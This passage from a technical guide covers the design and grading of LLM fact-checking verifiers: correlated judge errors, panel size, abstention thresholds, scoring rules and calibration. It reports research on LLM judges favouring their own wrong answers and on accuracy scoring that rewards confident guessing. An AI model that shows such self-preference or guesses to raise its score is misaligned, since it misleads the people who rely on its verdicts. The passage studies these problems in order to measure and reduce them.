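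For example, suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. A weaker model answers 60 correctly, including 55 of the judge's 80 and 5 of the 20 that the judge got wrong. Both are wrong on the remaining 15. If each picked at random among the three wrong options, they would match on 5 of these, and the judge would credit the model with 55 + 5 = 60, its true score. The score rises to 64 if they match on 60% of the 15, and to 67 for a close sibling that matches on 80%.

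The 60% figure is realistic, since Kim and colleagues found that pairs of models on a 71-model leaderboard chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

After controlling for accuracy and other characteristics, models from the same developer agreed on errors only about 2 points more on the first leaderboard and 7 points more on the second. Sharing an architecture added another 8 points on the second. Accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when made by different companies. Choosing a model from another provider therefore removes only part of this agreement, and what remains may be larger for the best models.

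### The dispute over self-preference

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) argues that earlier studies greatly overstated self-preference. In those studies, a model compared its own answer with another model's, and researchers counted how often it chose its own when the other was better. But a model that got a question wrong may also struggle to tell which answer is right, so it could choose the worse one whoever wrote it.

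One control for self-preference replaces the judge's answer with a third model's answer that was also worse than the alternative. Only the extra votes for the judge's own answer count as self-preference. Repeating four earlier experiments with this control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

The remaining self-preference varied by task, but it persisted on factual questions. It almost vanished on a set of mathematics problems. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, 7 of 11 judges still significantly favoured their own wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, all three judges tested did the same, by 9 to 12 percentage points.

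The 89.6% doesn't mean that most of the wrong verdicts go away. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answer an average 65% probability of beating a correct one, compared with about 42% for other models' wrong answers. Self-preference is the 23-point difference. The other 42 points reflect weak judgement, including any mistakes that Llama shares with the other models, and these errors are just as harmful to someone relying on the verdict.

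Shared mistakes could also explain some of the remaining 23 points, since the third model's answer might be wrong in a different way. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Their results were similar, though less precise, which suggests that something other than the answer itself, perhaps the wording or reasoning, explains the extra votes.

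Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for quality differently. They paired responses to open-ended questions only if two reference models had scored the responses within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. They compared how often a judge chose its own response with a baseline that excluded its responses. Several capable judges among the 20 models still strongly preferred their own text. The scores covered qualities such as depth and clarity as well as accuracy, so the result is better evidence of bias when judging style than when checking facts.

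The strongest evidence against the idea that models are reluctant to accept correction comes from a task where a program can decide who is right. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) had four mid-tier models write drafts under instructions such as using only capital letters. A program found drafts that broke an instruction and confirmed that a small edit would fix each one. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from another family made the same choice in a new conversation.

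Over 85 drafts, models rejected 15.3% of the valid edits to drafts they had written, while other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 percentage points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7) means that the authors weren't detectably more resistant to correction. The program settled whether each edit was valid, and each author decided in its original conversation, so it was judging edits to a draft it had actually written. But the two groups of judges were not equally strict. Authors from all four families rejected between 14% and 18% of edits, while the other models rejected between 9% and 44%.

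Guey and Bougault's results don't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points, and they did not test factual revision. Their experiment also leaves out the hardest part of verification, because somebody had already found the error and written the correction. A model could accept every such correction and still miss false dates in its own statements.

The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Roytburg and colleagues show that much of what looks like self-preference is poor judgement of hard questions. Jin and colleagues show that a model can be worse at catching its own errors than other models' errors, even after allowing for leniency, and that it often repeats its own errors when it starts again. Splitting a text into statements may further reduce self-preference, because the splitting program rewrites sentences in a plain style, but it leaves a false date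 unchanged.

### What helps a single verifier

Starting a fresh conversation and hiding who wrote a statement are easy precautions, but they don't prevent shared mistakes. Jin and colleagues did both, and all six models still accepted their own errors more readily. In an early trial with two models, Guey and Bougault varied only whether the prompt described a draft as the model's own or another's. The models accepted 44.3% of valid edits when the draft was described as their own and 43.5% when it was described as another's.

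Reasoning before the verdict doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that it did in some cases, but self-preference seemed to increase in Qwen models and in the MMLU results overall.

When a model checks its own answers, having it solve the problem again and accept any answer that matches its new one can lead it to accept more wrong answers. The model may make the same mistake twice, so that the second answer appears to confirm the first. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, this method raised the false acceptance rate from 68–76%, depending on the dataset, to 83–95%.

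Jin and colleagues had more success with a check that looks for evidence to distinguish two possible answers. The model first produces a rival answer without seeing the original, then writes a neutral question that would distinguish the two. A second call answers that question from the image without seeing either answer. A third call receives this observation and both answers, in random order, and decides which answer the observation supports. The average false acceptance rate was 39.5%, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method.

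This was still far from reliable. Balanced accuracy rose only from 57.8% to 61.2%, and guessing would score 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected.

For text, the equivalent would be to turn "The bridge opened in 1932" into "When did the bridge open?", have a separate call search for the answer, and then compare the dates. The evidence it finds has to address the disputed detail. In another of Jin and colleagues' tests, models judged where a marked region lay in an image. They were correct in 48% of attempts without help, 57% with the relevant coordinate, and 44% with a true but irrelevant one. Similarly, more passages about the bridge won't help if none gives its opening date. None of these experiments measured how much searching reduces a verifier's excess acceptance of its own errors.

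Given Lu and colleagues' results, the best-supported change for a developer who must rely on a model's memory is to use a verifier from another family. But models from different families can still make similar errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. Leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Among smaller open models, errors were more correlated within families than across them on one dataset, but less correlated on another.

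For a developer choosing between two verifiers, their false acceptance rates on the generator's false statements are therefore a better guide than their model families.

### Why a panel can amount to one or two judges

A panel of judges should outperform a single judge if its members make different mistakes. To check this, researchers record a 1 for each item a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each it gets right, then calculate the correlation between two judges' records. Suppose two judges each get 20 of 100 items wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 4 items, and the correlation would be zero. If both are wrong on 12, the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5.

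For *k* judges with an average error correlation of *r*, the effective number of independent judges is

effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Three judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones. Adding more judges moves the effective number toward 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, so a panel with this correlation is never equivalent to more than two independent judges.

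*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models' main task was to decide whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to checking a statement against a fixed document and giving one of three verdicts. The table compares this panel with the panels of Hossain and colleagues, whose judges chose the better of two responses.

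| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Those three and three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
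| Those six and the five open models, one prompt each (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The effective number describes how much the votes reduce random error in an average, but it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. The three leading models in the third row were right 92% of the time individually and 93.3% by majority vote. The eleven-model panel contained far more independent information by this measure but reached only 91.5%, because it included weaker judges.

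The errors of strong and weak judges have a low correlation partly because their error rates differ. If one judge is wrong on 8% of items and another on 34%, the correlation between their errors can't exceed about 0.41, even if the weaker judge repeats every one of the stronger judge's mistakes. A low correlation can therefore mean that the weaker judge adds many errors of its own.

On Kohli's main dataset, the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time. A simulation in which the judges had the same individual error rates but voted independently predicted about 94%. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The comparison slightly favours the single judge, because Kohli chose it using the same labels used to score it, and a developer without labels might choose a worse one.

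All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, but they were wrong on 29 of those. A developer who answers "not sure" when the judges disagree would still give a wrong decisive verdict on all 29.

Some of these errors may be defensible. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people, and the dataset includes many items on which people disagree. If the models share a reasonable minority reading, the calculation counts it as a shared mistake. Kohli's simulation accounted for how much people disagreed, but that disagreement explained only 7% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy, or 13.5% with finer categories.

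Judges with different designs can still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On 84 of Jev's most confident mistakes, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, against about 50% expected if their errors were independent. The result was similar for a second model of Jev's type, at 86.5% against 48%.

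Human raters had disagreed on most of Jev's confident mistakes that had several ratings, so ambiguity may explain part of the overlap. Still, a second judge caught few of the first judge's most confident errors, and combining the judges' verdicts did not significantly outperform the most accurate single judge.

Asking one model repeatedly gives even less independent information. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated answers from the same Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the formula above, five answers from a Qwen3 model provide as much information as 1.0 independent judges, and five from a MiniMax model as much as about 1.3.

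Giving each family one vote can stop a large family from dominating a panel. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, studied 17 vision-language models from eight families, with five of the models from one family. The correlation in whether two models answered correctly was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. On one of three benchmarks, the best model was right and the majority wrong on 2.5% of the questions. Voting within each family first, then between families, corrected about a quarter of these. A version that gave stronger families more weight raised overall accuracy by 0.5 points on that benchmark but lowered it by 0.6 points on another, where the largest family was especially good at reading text in images.

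Correlated votes can also make a difference between two generators look more certain than it is. If ten judges each assess 100 items, treating the 1,000 votes as independent understates the uncertainty. Hossain and colleagues compared this calculation with one that treats each item as a single observation. In 22% of comparisons on factual items, and 28% on another category, the difference was statistically significant only when the votes were treated as independent. A factuality score based on a panel should therefore treat each statement as one observation, however many judges voted on it.

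Before paying for a second verifier, a developer can count the false statements that both verifiers accept. Suppose each accepts 60 of the 200 false statements in a labelled sample, a rate of 30%. If their errors were independent, both would accept about 18, and rejecting any statement that either verifier rejects would reduce false acceptance to 9%. If both accept 45, the same rule reduces it only to 22.5%. No voting rule, including Jain and colleagues' minority veto, can reject those 45. Rejecting a statement when only one verifier rejects it can also reject more true statements, so the developer should count those too.

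## Choosing when the verifier should decline and grading it for that

A verifier should answer "not sure" when a decisive verdict would, on average, do more harm than declining. A developer who knows the probability that a statement is true and how harmful each mistake would be can use simple arithmetic to work out when that happens. The same arithmetic shows which grading rules reward a verifier for declining at the right time, and that some common rules never do.

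### Two thresholds from three costs

Let *p* be the probability that a statement is true, *A* the cost of a false acceptance, *R* the cost of a false rejection and *d* the cost of declining. Correct verdicts cost nothing. The expected costs are then

- yes: (1 − *p*) × *A*
- no: *p* × *R*
- not sure: *d*

A yes has a lower expected loss than declining when (1 − *p*)*A* < *d*, which means *p* > 1 − *d*/*A*. A no has a lower expected loss than declining when *pR* < *d*, or *p* < *d*/*R*. The verifier should decline when *p* is between these two thresholds. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) credit C. K. Chow, who published on this problem in 1970, with formalising the trade-off between errors and rejections.

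Suppose the penalty is 4 for a false acceptance, 1 for a false rejection and 0.5 for declining. The verifier should accept a claim if the probability that it is true is above 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875, reject it if the probability is below 0.5/1 = 0.5, and decline in between.

| Probability of truth | Cost of yes | Cost of no | Cost of "not sure" | Best verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Yes |
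| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Not sure |
| 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Not sure |
| 0.30 | 2.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | No |

Declining is never worthwhile if the lower threshold reaches the upper one, which happens when *d* is at least *AR*/(*A* + *R*), or 4/5 = 0.8 with the values above. The verifier should then use a single threshold of *A*/(*A* + *R*), also 0.8 here, and say yes above it and no below it. When the two errors are equally bad (*A* = *R*), declining is worthwhile only if *d* is less than half of *A*.

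A developer can check a verifier against these thresholds without seeing any probabilities. In the earlier example of 1,000 statements, 92% of those that received a yes were true, as were 57% of those that received "not sure" and 33% of those that received a no. All three groups fall in the right range on average. The total penalty is 350, from 60 wrong yes verdicts at 4 each, 40 wrong no verdicts at 1 each, and 140 "not sure" verdicts at 0.5 each. Treating every "not sure" as a no would raise the total only to 360, so the third verdict helps only slightly, and it would make the total worse if the penalty for declining were above 0.57.

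*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), a study of scientific claims, assumes a larger penalty for false support than for false refutation and no penalty for declining. With *d* = 0, the thresholds become 1 and 0, so a verifier that applied these penalties exactly would decline every statement it was not certain about.

### What common grading rules reward

To compare or train verifiers, a developer has to turn these costs into a grade. The table below assumes every reference label is "true" or "false". The last two columns grade two verifiers from the earlier example. The cautious one gave 760 right verdicts, 100 wrong ones and 140 "not sure". The other guessed on 91 ambiguous statements that the cautious one declined, and gave 806 right, 145 wrong and 49 "not sure".

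| Rule | Right | Wrong | Not sure | Declining is best when *p* is | Cautious verifier | Guessing verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | never | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Half credit | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | never | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Squared error (lower is better) | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.135 | 0.157 |
| Penalty of 3 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Penalty of 9 | 1 | −9 | 0 | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.14 | −0.50 |

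Half credit for declining gives a verifier no reason to decline. The more likely verdict has at least a 50% chance of being right, so it earns at least 0.5 on average. Declining ties with that verdict at *p* = 0.5 and scores lower on average at any other *p*.

Under the squared-error rule, a yes counts as 1, a no as 0 and "not sure" as 0.5, and the penalty is the squared distance from the truth. If the claim has probability *p* of being true, the average penalty is 1 − *p* for a yes and *p* for a no. The penalty for declining is always 0.5² = 0.25, so declining is best when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.75.

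The penalty rules deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error, where *t* is the chance of being right above which a decisive verdict scores better than declining. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3. A verdict with a 75% chance of being right then earns an average of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points, the same as declining. This rule has the same effect as giving 1 point for a correct verdict, 0.75 for "not sure" and 0 for an error, which are the scores the squared-error rule gives when the squared error is subtracted from 1. Under the penalty of 9, both verifiers score below zero, so declining every statement would have earned more.

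None of these rules distinguishes false acceptances from false rejections. If one is worse than the other, the developer can use the loss from each outcome as its grade, for example −4 for a false acceptance, −1 for a false rejection, −0.5 for a "not sure" verdict and 0 for a correct one.

*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* compares an agent that could answer "uncertain" with a search-based checker that had to choose a verdict. Both were built on GPT-5.4 and tested on 95 claims. The agent got 87 right and 2 wrong and declined 6, while the checker got 93 right and 2 wrong. The paper emphasises that 97.8% of the agent's decisive verdicts were correct, but the checker was right on 97.9% of the full set. Declining did not reduce the number of errors, so the checker scores higher under every rule in the table. With so few claims and errors, though, the result is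 weak evidence of how the two would compare on harder material.

The paper also graded probabilities with squared error, which is a different rule from the one in the table. It counted "uncertain" as 0.5 and used the stated confidence for every other verdict. If a verifier assigns a statement a 70% probability of being true, its expected squared error is 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.25 if it answers "uncertain". When a verifier can report its probability, answering "uncertain" instead only discards information. The six "uncertain" verdicts account for about 41% of the agent's total squared error.

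The paper's calibration measure is even harsher, because it counts "uncertain" as a wrong verdict and keeps the confidence the agent attached to it. An agent that is rightly confident that the evidence is inconclusive therefore looks overconfident. A developer should instead calculate calibration from the agent's estimate of the probability that the statement is true.

### Proper scoring rules and thresholds

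A scoring rule for probabilities is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. Squared error is proper. If the true probability is *p* and the verifier reports *q*, the expected squared error is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *q* = *p*. By contrast, a rule that scored the simple distance from the truth would not be proper, because a verifier that believed 70% would do best by reporting 100%.

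Squared error can be derived by averaging penalties over acceptance thresholds. Suppose someone accepts a statement whenever *q* exceeds a threshold *c*, and the penalty is *c* for a false acceptance and 1 − *c* for a false rejection. With these penalties, *c* is the right threshold. If the statement is true, they wrongly reject it at every threshold above *q*, and the average penalty over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is (1 − *q*)²/2. If it is false, the average is *q*²/2. Squared error is twice the average in both cases. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that proper scoring rules in general are mixtures of such threshold scores.

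This helps a developer choose between the two kinds of grade. A threshold score checks only whether the probabilities fall on the right side of one cutoff, so it suits a verifier with fixed, known costs. Squared error tests every cutoff at once, so it suits a verifier that will serve several users or whose costs may change, but it gives equal weight to cutoffs that nobody will use.

### Why accuracy alone encourages guessing

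In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary benchmarks lead models to guess. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, then some guess always has a higher expected score than declining, whatever the model believes. Developers choose training methods and models partly by these scores, so the incentive affects the models they release. Of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave a little.

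Their comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA illustrates the effect. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the prompt told both models never to decline, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, at 21.8% compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

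The incentive to guess is stronger for verifiers. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will almost always be wrong, so it gains little. A verifier that picks the likelier of yes and no can expect to be right at least half the time if its beliefs are accurate. Under accuracy scoring, it therefore loses at least half a point on average each time it answers "not sure" instead.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question so that a model can adjust to it. An earlier version of the argument, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), words this as an instruction to answer only above a given confidence, followed by the penalty for mistakes. (It misprints the penalty for 75% confidence as 2 instead of 3.) When the rule is stated, caution can raise a model's score. In one test, models answered each question twice and declined if their two answers disagreed. This lowered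 Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61 under ordinary accuracy, but raised it from 0.46 to 0.55 under a stated penalty of 1. The three other models tested also improved with the penalty.

This addresses the grading but not whether models can follow the rule. The four models declined more often as the stated threshold rose. But before the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

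### When "not enough evidence" is itself the correct label

A "not sure" verdict can match the reference label only if the dataset has a label such as "not enough evidence". Giving that label is different from declining to give any label, and the system built by Abdaljalil and colleagues keeps the two separate. It first labels a claim "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information", then withholds the label, even if it is "not enough information", when its confidence is too low. For example, a verifier can be confident in "not enough information" after reading a short document that doesn't mention the prize in a claim, but it should withhold a label if it can't work out which prize the claim refers to.

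The expected grade then depends on the probabilities of all three labels. Suppose a verifier gives "supports" a 30% chance of being correct, "refutes" 10% and "not enough information" 60%. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, it should choose "not enough information", which earns 0.6 on average. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, that choice earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it is better to withhold a verdict and earn 0. Scoring "not enough information" and a withheld verdict as the same "not sure" would hide this difference.

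Giving full credit for "not enough information" creates another way to score well without checking anything. When Abdaljalil and colleagues switched off the step that compared claims with evidence, their system fell back on a default, non-committal label, and its accuracy on one dataset rose from about 40% to nearly 100%. They warn that this result is meaningless. It suggests that almost every claim in that test carried the default label, and the full system's F1 scores are consistent with this. The test therefore can't show whether the system declined at the right times. A developer should always report the score a verifier would get by giving every claim the same label, including "not enough information".

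For a verifier that gives reasons, as in the earlier sample instruction, NO EVIDENCE can count as an answer about the evidence, while AMBIGUOUS counts as declining to answer. If the labels record only whether statements are true, both verdicts count as declining.

### Telling the model the threshold

The simplest way to apply a threshold is to put it in the prompt. Moon tested this on 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), using 500 short factual questions. Moon prompted them to abstain if their probability of being correct was below a stated threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%.

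The threshold itself had almost no effect. With the extra line in place, raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the rate fell by 5.5 points, although a stricter threshold should never make a model answer more. One model decided inconsistently on up to 40% of the questions, for example by abstaining at one threshold and answering at a higher one.

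Abstention was already at 93% for the lowest threshold, so it had little room to rise. But four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions also raised their rate by at most 3.4 points. The wording of the rule mattered more than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, one paraphrase of the rule produced an abstention rate of 35% and another produced 10%. A line that allowed the model to say "I don't know", with no threshold, produced 55%.

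Moon then gave the models the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether they would give it or abstain, so they only had to compare that number with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models did better (Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31), but they still barely adjusted to the threshold when answering questions themselves.

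Other models have shown the same rigidity. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the stated penalty for an error from 0.1 to 100 and found that models almost never abstained, even on very hard questions. When a program applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence, all ten models scored higher on the hardest benchmark. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's penalty-adjusted score rose from −0.69 to almost zero. But all ten scores stayed negative because the models' stated confidence was too high.

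Training the model to follow thresholds has had limited success. After Moon trained OLMo 3 7B at two thresholds, it answered 17% of questions at 0.3, a threshold it had not been trained on, but 31% at the stricter 0.5. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, it answered 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, where it should have declined most. Terven and colleagues tried four forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B and found no consistent gain.

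These abstention rates don't transfer to verifiers, because all these models were answering questions, which requires them to produce the answer. A verifier is given a statement, often with evidence, and only has to choose between two verdicts or decline. The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested also responded to the threshold more than Moon's small models did.

A verifier that often returns "not sure" may do so because of how the prompt offers that verdict, as earlier results on fact-checking prompts also suggest. A developer can test this by running the same labelled sample with two stated thresholds. At the stricter threshold, coverage should not rise, and no statement should change from "not sure" to a decisive verdict. If many statements fail this test, beyond the changes that also occur between identical runs, the verifier isn't applying the threshold correctly, though passing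 doesn't prove that it is.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

The alternative is to let the verifier supply only a score and have a program make the decision. This takes five steps.

1. Run the verifier on a labelled sample and record a score for each statement, such as P(True).
2. Fit a curve that converts each score into the share of statements with that score that are true.
3. Calculate the two thresholds from the costs.
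4. Check the result on labelled statements that played no part in fitting the curve.
5. Convert the score of each new statement with the same curve, and answer yes, no or "not sure" according to the thresholds.

For step 2, Terven and colleagues take *z*, the difference between the model's raw scores for the words "True" and "False", and fit two numbers, α and β, in

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(α*z* + β)).

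Suppose a verifier is overconfident, and the fit gives α = 0.4 and β = −0.3. A raw P(True) of 0.99 (*z* = 4.6) becomes a probability of 0.82. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.875, the program then answers "not sure". A raw 0.999 becomes 0.92, so the program answers "yes".

Skipping the conversion can greatly lower the score. When Moon applied a threshold of 0.75 to OLMo 3 7B's raw P(True), with a penalty of 3 for errors, the average score was −0.89 per question. A conversion fitted on 100 labelled questions raised it to −0.04. Fitting on 200 raised it to +0.02, slightly better than declining every question, and fitting on all 2,540 raised it only to +0.04.

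The conversion changes what a score means but not the order of the statements, so it can't fix a score that often ranks false statements above true ones. To see how well a score orders the verdicts, developers use a risk–coverage curve. They sort the verdicts from most to least confident, then plot the selective error at each level of coverage. The invented example below shows four points on such a curve for 1,000 statements.

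| Statements decided | Wrong verdicts | Selective error | Error rate among the statements just added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 2% | 2% |
| 500 | 25 | 5% | 7% |
| 800 | 80 | 10% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 180 | 18% | 50% |

If each error carries a penalty of 1 and each "not sure" a penalty of 0.15, deciding 500 statements gives the lowest total of these points, 25 + 500 × 0.15 = 100. Deciding 800 raises the total to 110 because the 300 extra verdicts were wrong 18% of the time, which exceeds the 0.15 penalty for declining. The last column is therefore the one to compare with that penalty, rather than the selective error, which is only 10% at 800. When false acceptances and false rejections carry different penalties, the developer needs a separate curve for each decisive verdict.

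A cutoff may look good on the labelled sample by chance. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, allow for this when choosing how confident a judge must be. They start with a very strict cutoff and lower it step by step. At each step they calculate an upper limit for the true error rate, and they stop before it exceeds the target. Suppose the target is 10% and 200 verdicts pass the cutoff. If 10 are wrong, the observed error is 5% and the upper limit, at 90% confidence, is about 8%, so the cutoff meets the target. If 16 are wrong, the observed error is 8% but the upper limit is about 11%, so the cutoff fails.

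One test applied the method to judges that chose the better of two summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the method met the target in 90.8% of the splits and gave a verdict on 55.7% of the items. Simply accepting every GPT-4 verdict with confidence above 90% met the target in only 42% of the splits.

This guarantee, like any external threshold, holds only if new items resemble the labelled ones. Moon fitted a conversion on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, whose questions range from well-known to obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the program let through 29% of the answers and scored worse than it would have by declining everything. When the conversion was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" prompt at a threshold of 0.5.

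Terven and colleagues saw a similar failure with a stronger method. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B on 8,000 labelled answers to predict which ones were correct. On new TriviaQA questions, the share of answers let through rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, and the error rate among them fell from 23.0% to 14.5%, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. On NQ-Open, a set of questions from a different source, the method still did worse than declining everything.

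These two experiments are closer to fact verification than the prompting tests, because a model judged whether a given answer was correct. But the model judged from memory, and the program only chose between showing an answer and withholding it. A three-verdict verifier also needs reliable probabilities at the low end, where its verdict is "no", and neither experiment tested those. A developer whose verifier moves from biographies to medical text should therefore refit the conversion with medical labels and check both thresholds.

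### Where the probability comes from

Stated confidence is the easiest score to collect but often the worst calibrated. The table compares it with alternatives by calibration error, the average gap in percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The first row is from the system described earlier that combines token probabilities with the consistency of the model's explanations. Jung and colleagues use simulated annotators, a method that shows the judge five different sets of example judgements and averages the resulting probabilities. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) trains a probe, a small formula that estimates from the model's internal activations whether its verdict is right.

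| Task and model | Stated confidence | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro (Wang, Khalid and colleagues) | 23.5 | 12.9 with token probability and consistency |
| Comparing chat responses, GPT-4 Turbo (Jung and colleagues) | 21.5 | 21.7 with token probability, 9.5 with simulated annotators |
| Harder comparisons, Llama 70B (Radharapu and colleagues) | 14.5 | 22.4 with a vote of ten answers, 7.7 with a probe |
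| Easier comparisons, Llama 70B (Radharapu and colleagues) | 4.5 | 4.1 with a vote of ten answers, 6.7 with a probe |

Only the first row is about checking claims. The others involve choosing between two responses, sometimes by taste, so they are weaker evidence about fact verifiers. The last two rows show that no method is best in every case. The probe was trained on other data and tended to be cautious. This helped on the harder set but hurt on the easier one, where the model's high stated confidence happened to be justified.

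Whether a score ranks right verdicts above wrong ones matters more than its calibration, which a developer can correct afterwards. GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence was higher for a right verdict than for a wrong one only 55% of the time, counting ties as half, and chance would give 50%. Token probability reached 64% and simulated annotators 72%. Even with simulated annotators, many wrong verdicts would score above any cutoff.

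The choice of method also depends on computing and access to the model. A probe adds almost no computing but needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an interface rarely give. A vote of ten answers works with any model but takes about ten times as much computing. P(True) needs one extra call and access to token probabilities. All of these methods measure the verifier's own uncertainty, so a wrong verdict can still pass the threshold if the verifier is confident in it, whether because it learned the mistake in training or because it overlooked a conflict in the evidence.

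### What happens to a declined statement

The penalty for declining, *d*, depends on what the program does with a "not sure" verdict. It can search again, pass the statement to a stronger verifier or a person, or show the verdict to the reader. Each option gives a different *d*, and therefore different thresholds.

Suppose a false acceptance costs $40 and a false rejection costs $10. Suppose also that people review each declined statement without mistakes for $7.50, about what Niwa and colleagues paid per claim. The verifier should then decline only when the probability that a statement is true is between 0.75 and 0.81, so it should decline very little.

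A stronger model might charge $0.05 per statement, but it also makes mistakes. If it accepts 10% of false statements and rejects 5% of true ones, declining a statement and sending it to this model costs 0.05 + (1 − *p*) × 0.1 × 40 + *p* × 0.05 × 10 on average. This is cheaper than answering yes when *p* is below 0.98 and cheaper than answering no when *p* is above 0.30, so the first verifier should decline when *p* is between those values. The example makes the stronger model look too accurate, because declined statements are harder than average and the two models are likely to share some mistakes. A developer should measure the second verifier's error rates on the statements that the first one declined.

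Jung and colleagues built such a chain from Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each with its own cutoff. On comparisons of chatbot responses, the chain gave verdicts on 79.1% of the items and agreed with people on over 80% of those. The two cheaper models gave 88.1% of the verdicts. On summaries, with a stricter target of 90% agreement, all three models declined 44% of the items. The chain tended to decline items that people also found subjective, so asking one more person wouldn't necessarily settle them.

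More searching takes little effort, but it can turn "not sure" verdicts into wrong ones as well as correct ones, as it did in Yao and colleagues' experiment. The program should apply the same thresholds after the second search as before it, with a conversion fitted on verdicts that followed a search.

Readers who see "not sure" should trust the statement less, but some may take the label to mean "probably fine". They will then believe the false statements, which made up 43% of the "not sure" group in the 1,000-statement example. If a quarter of readers do this and the penalty for accepting a false statement is 4, the misunderstanding adds 0.25 × 0.43 × 4 = 0.43 to the average penalty for each "not sure". This raises the total from 0.5 to 0.93, whereas rejecting these statements would carry an average penalty of only 0.57.

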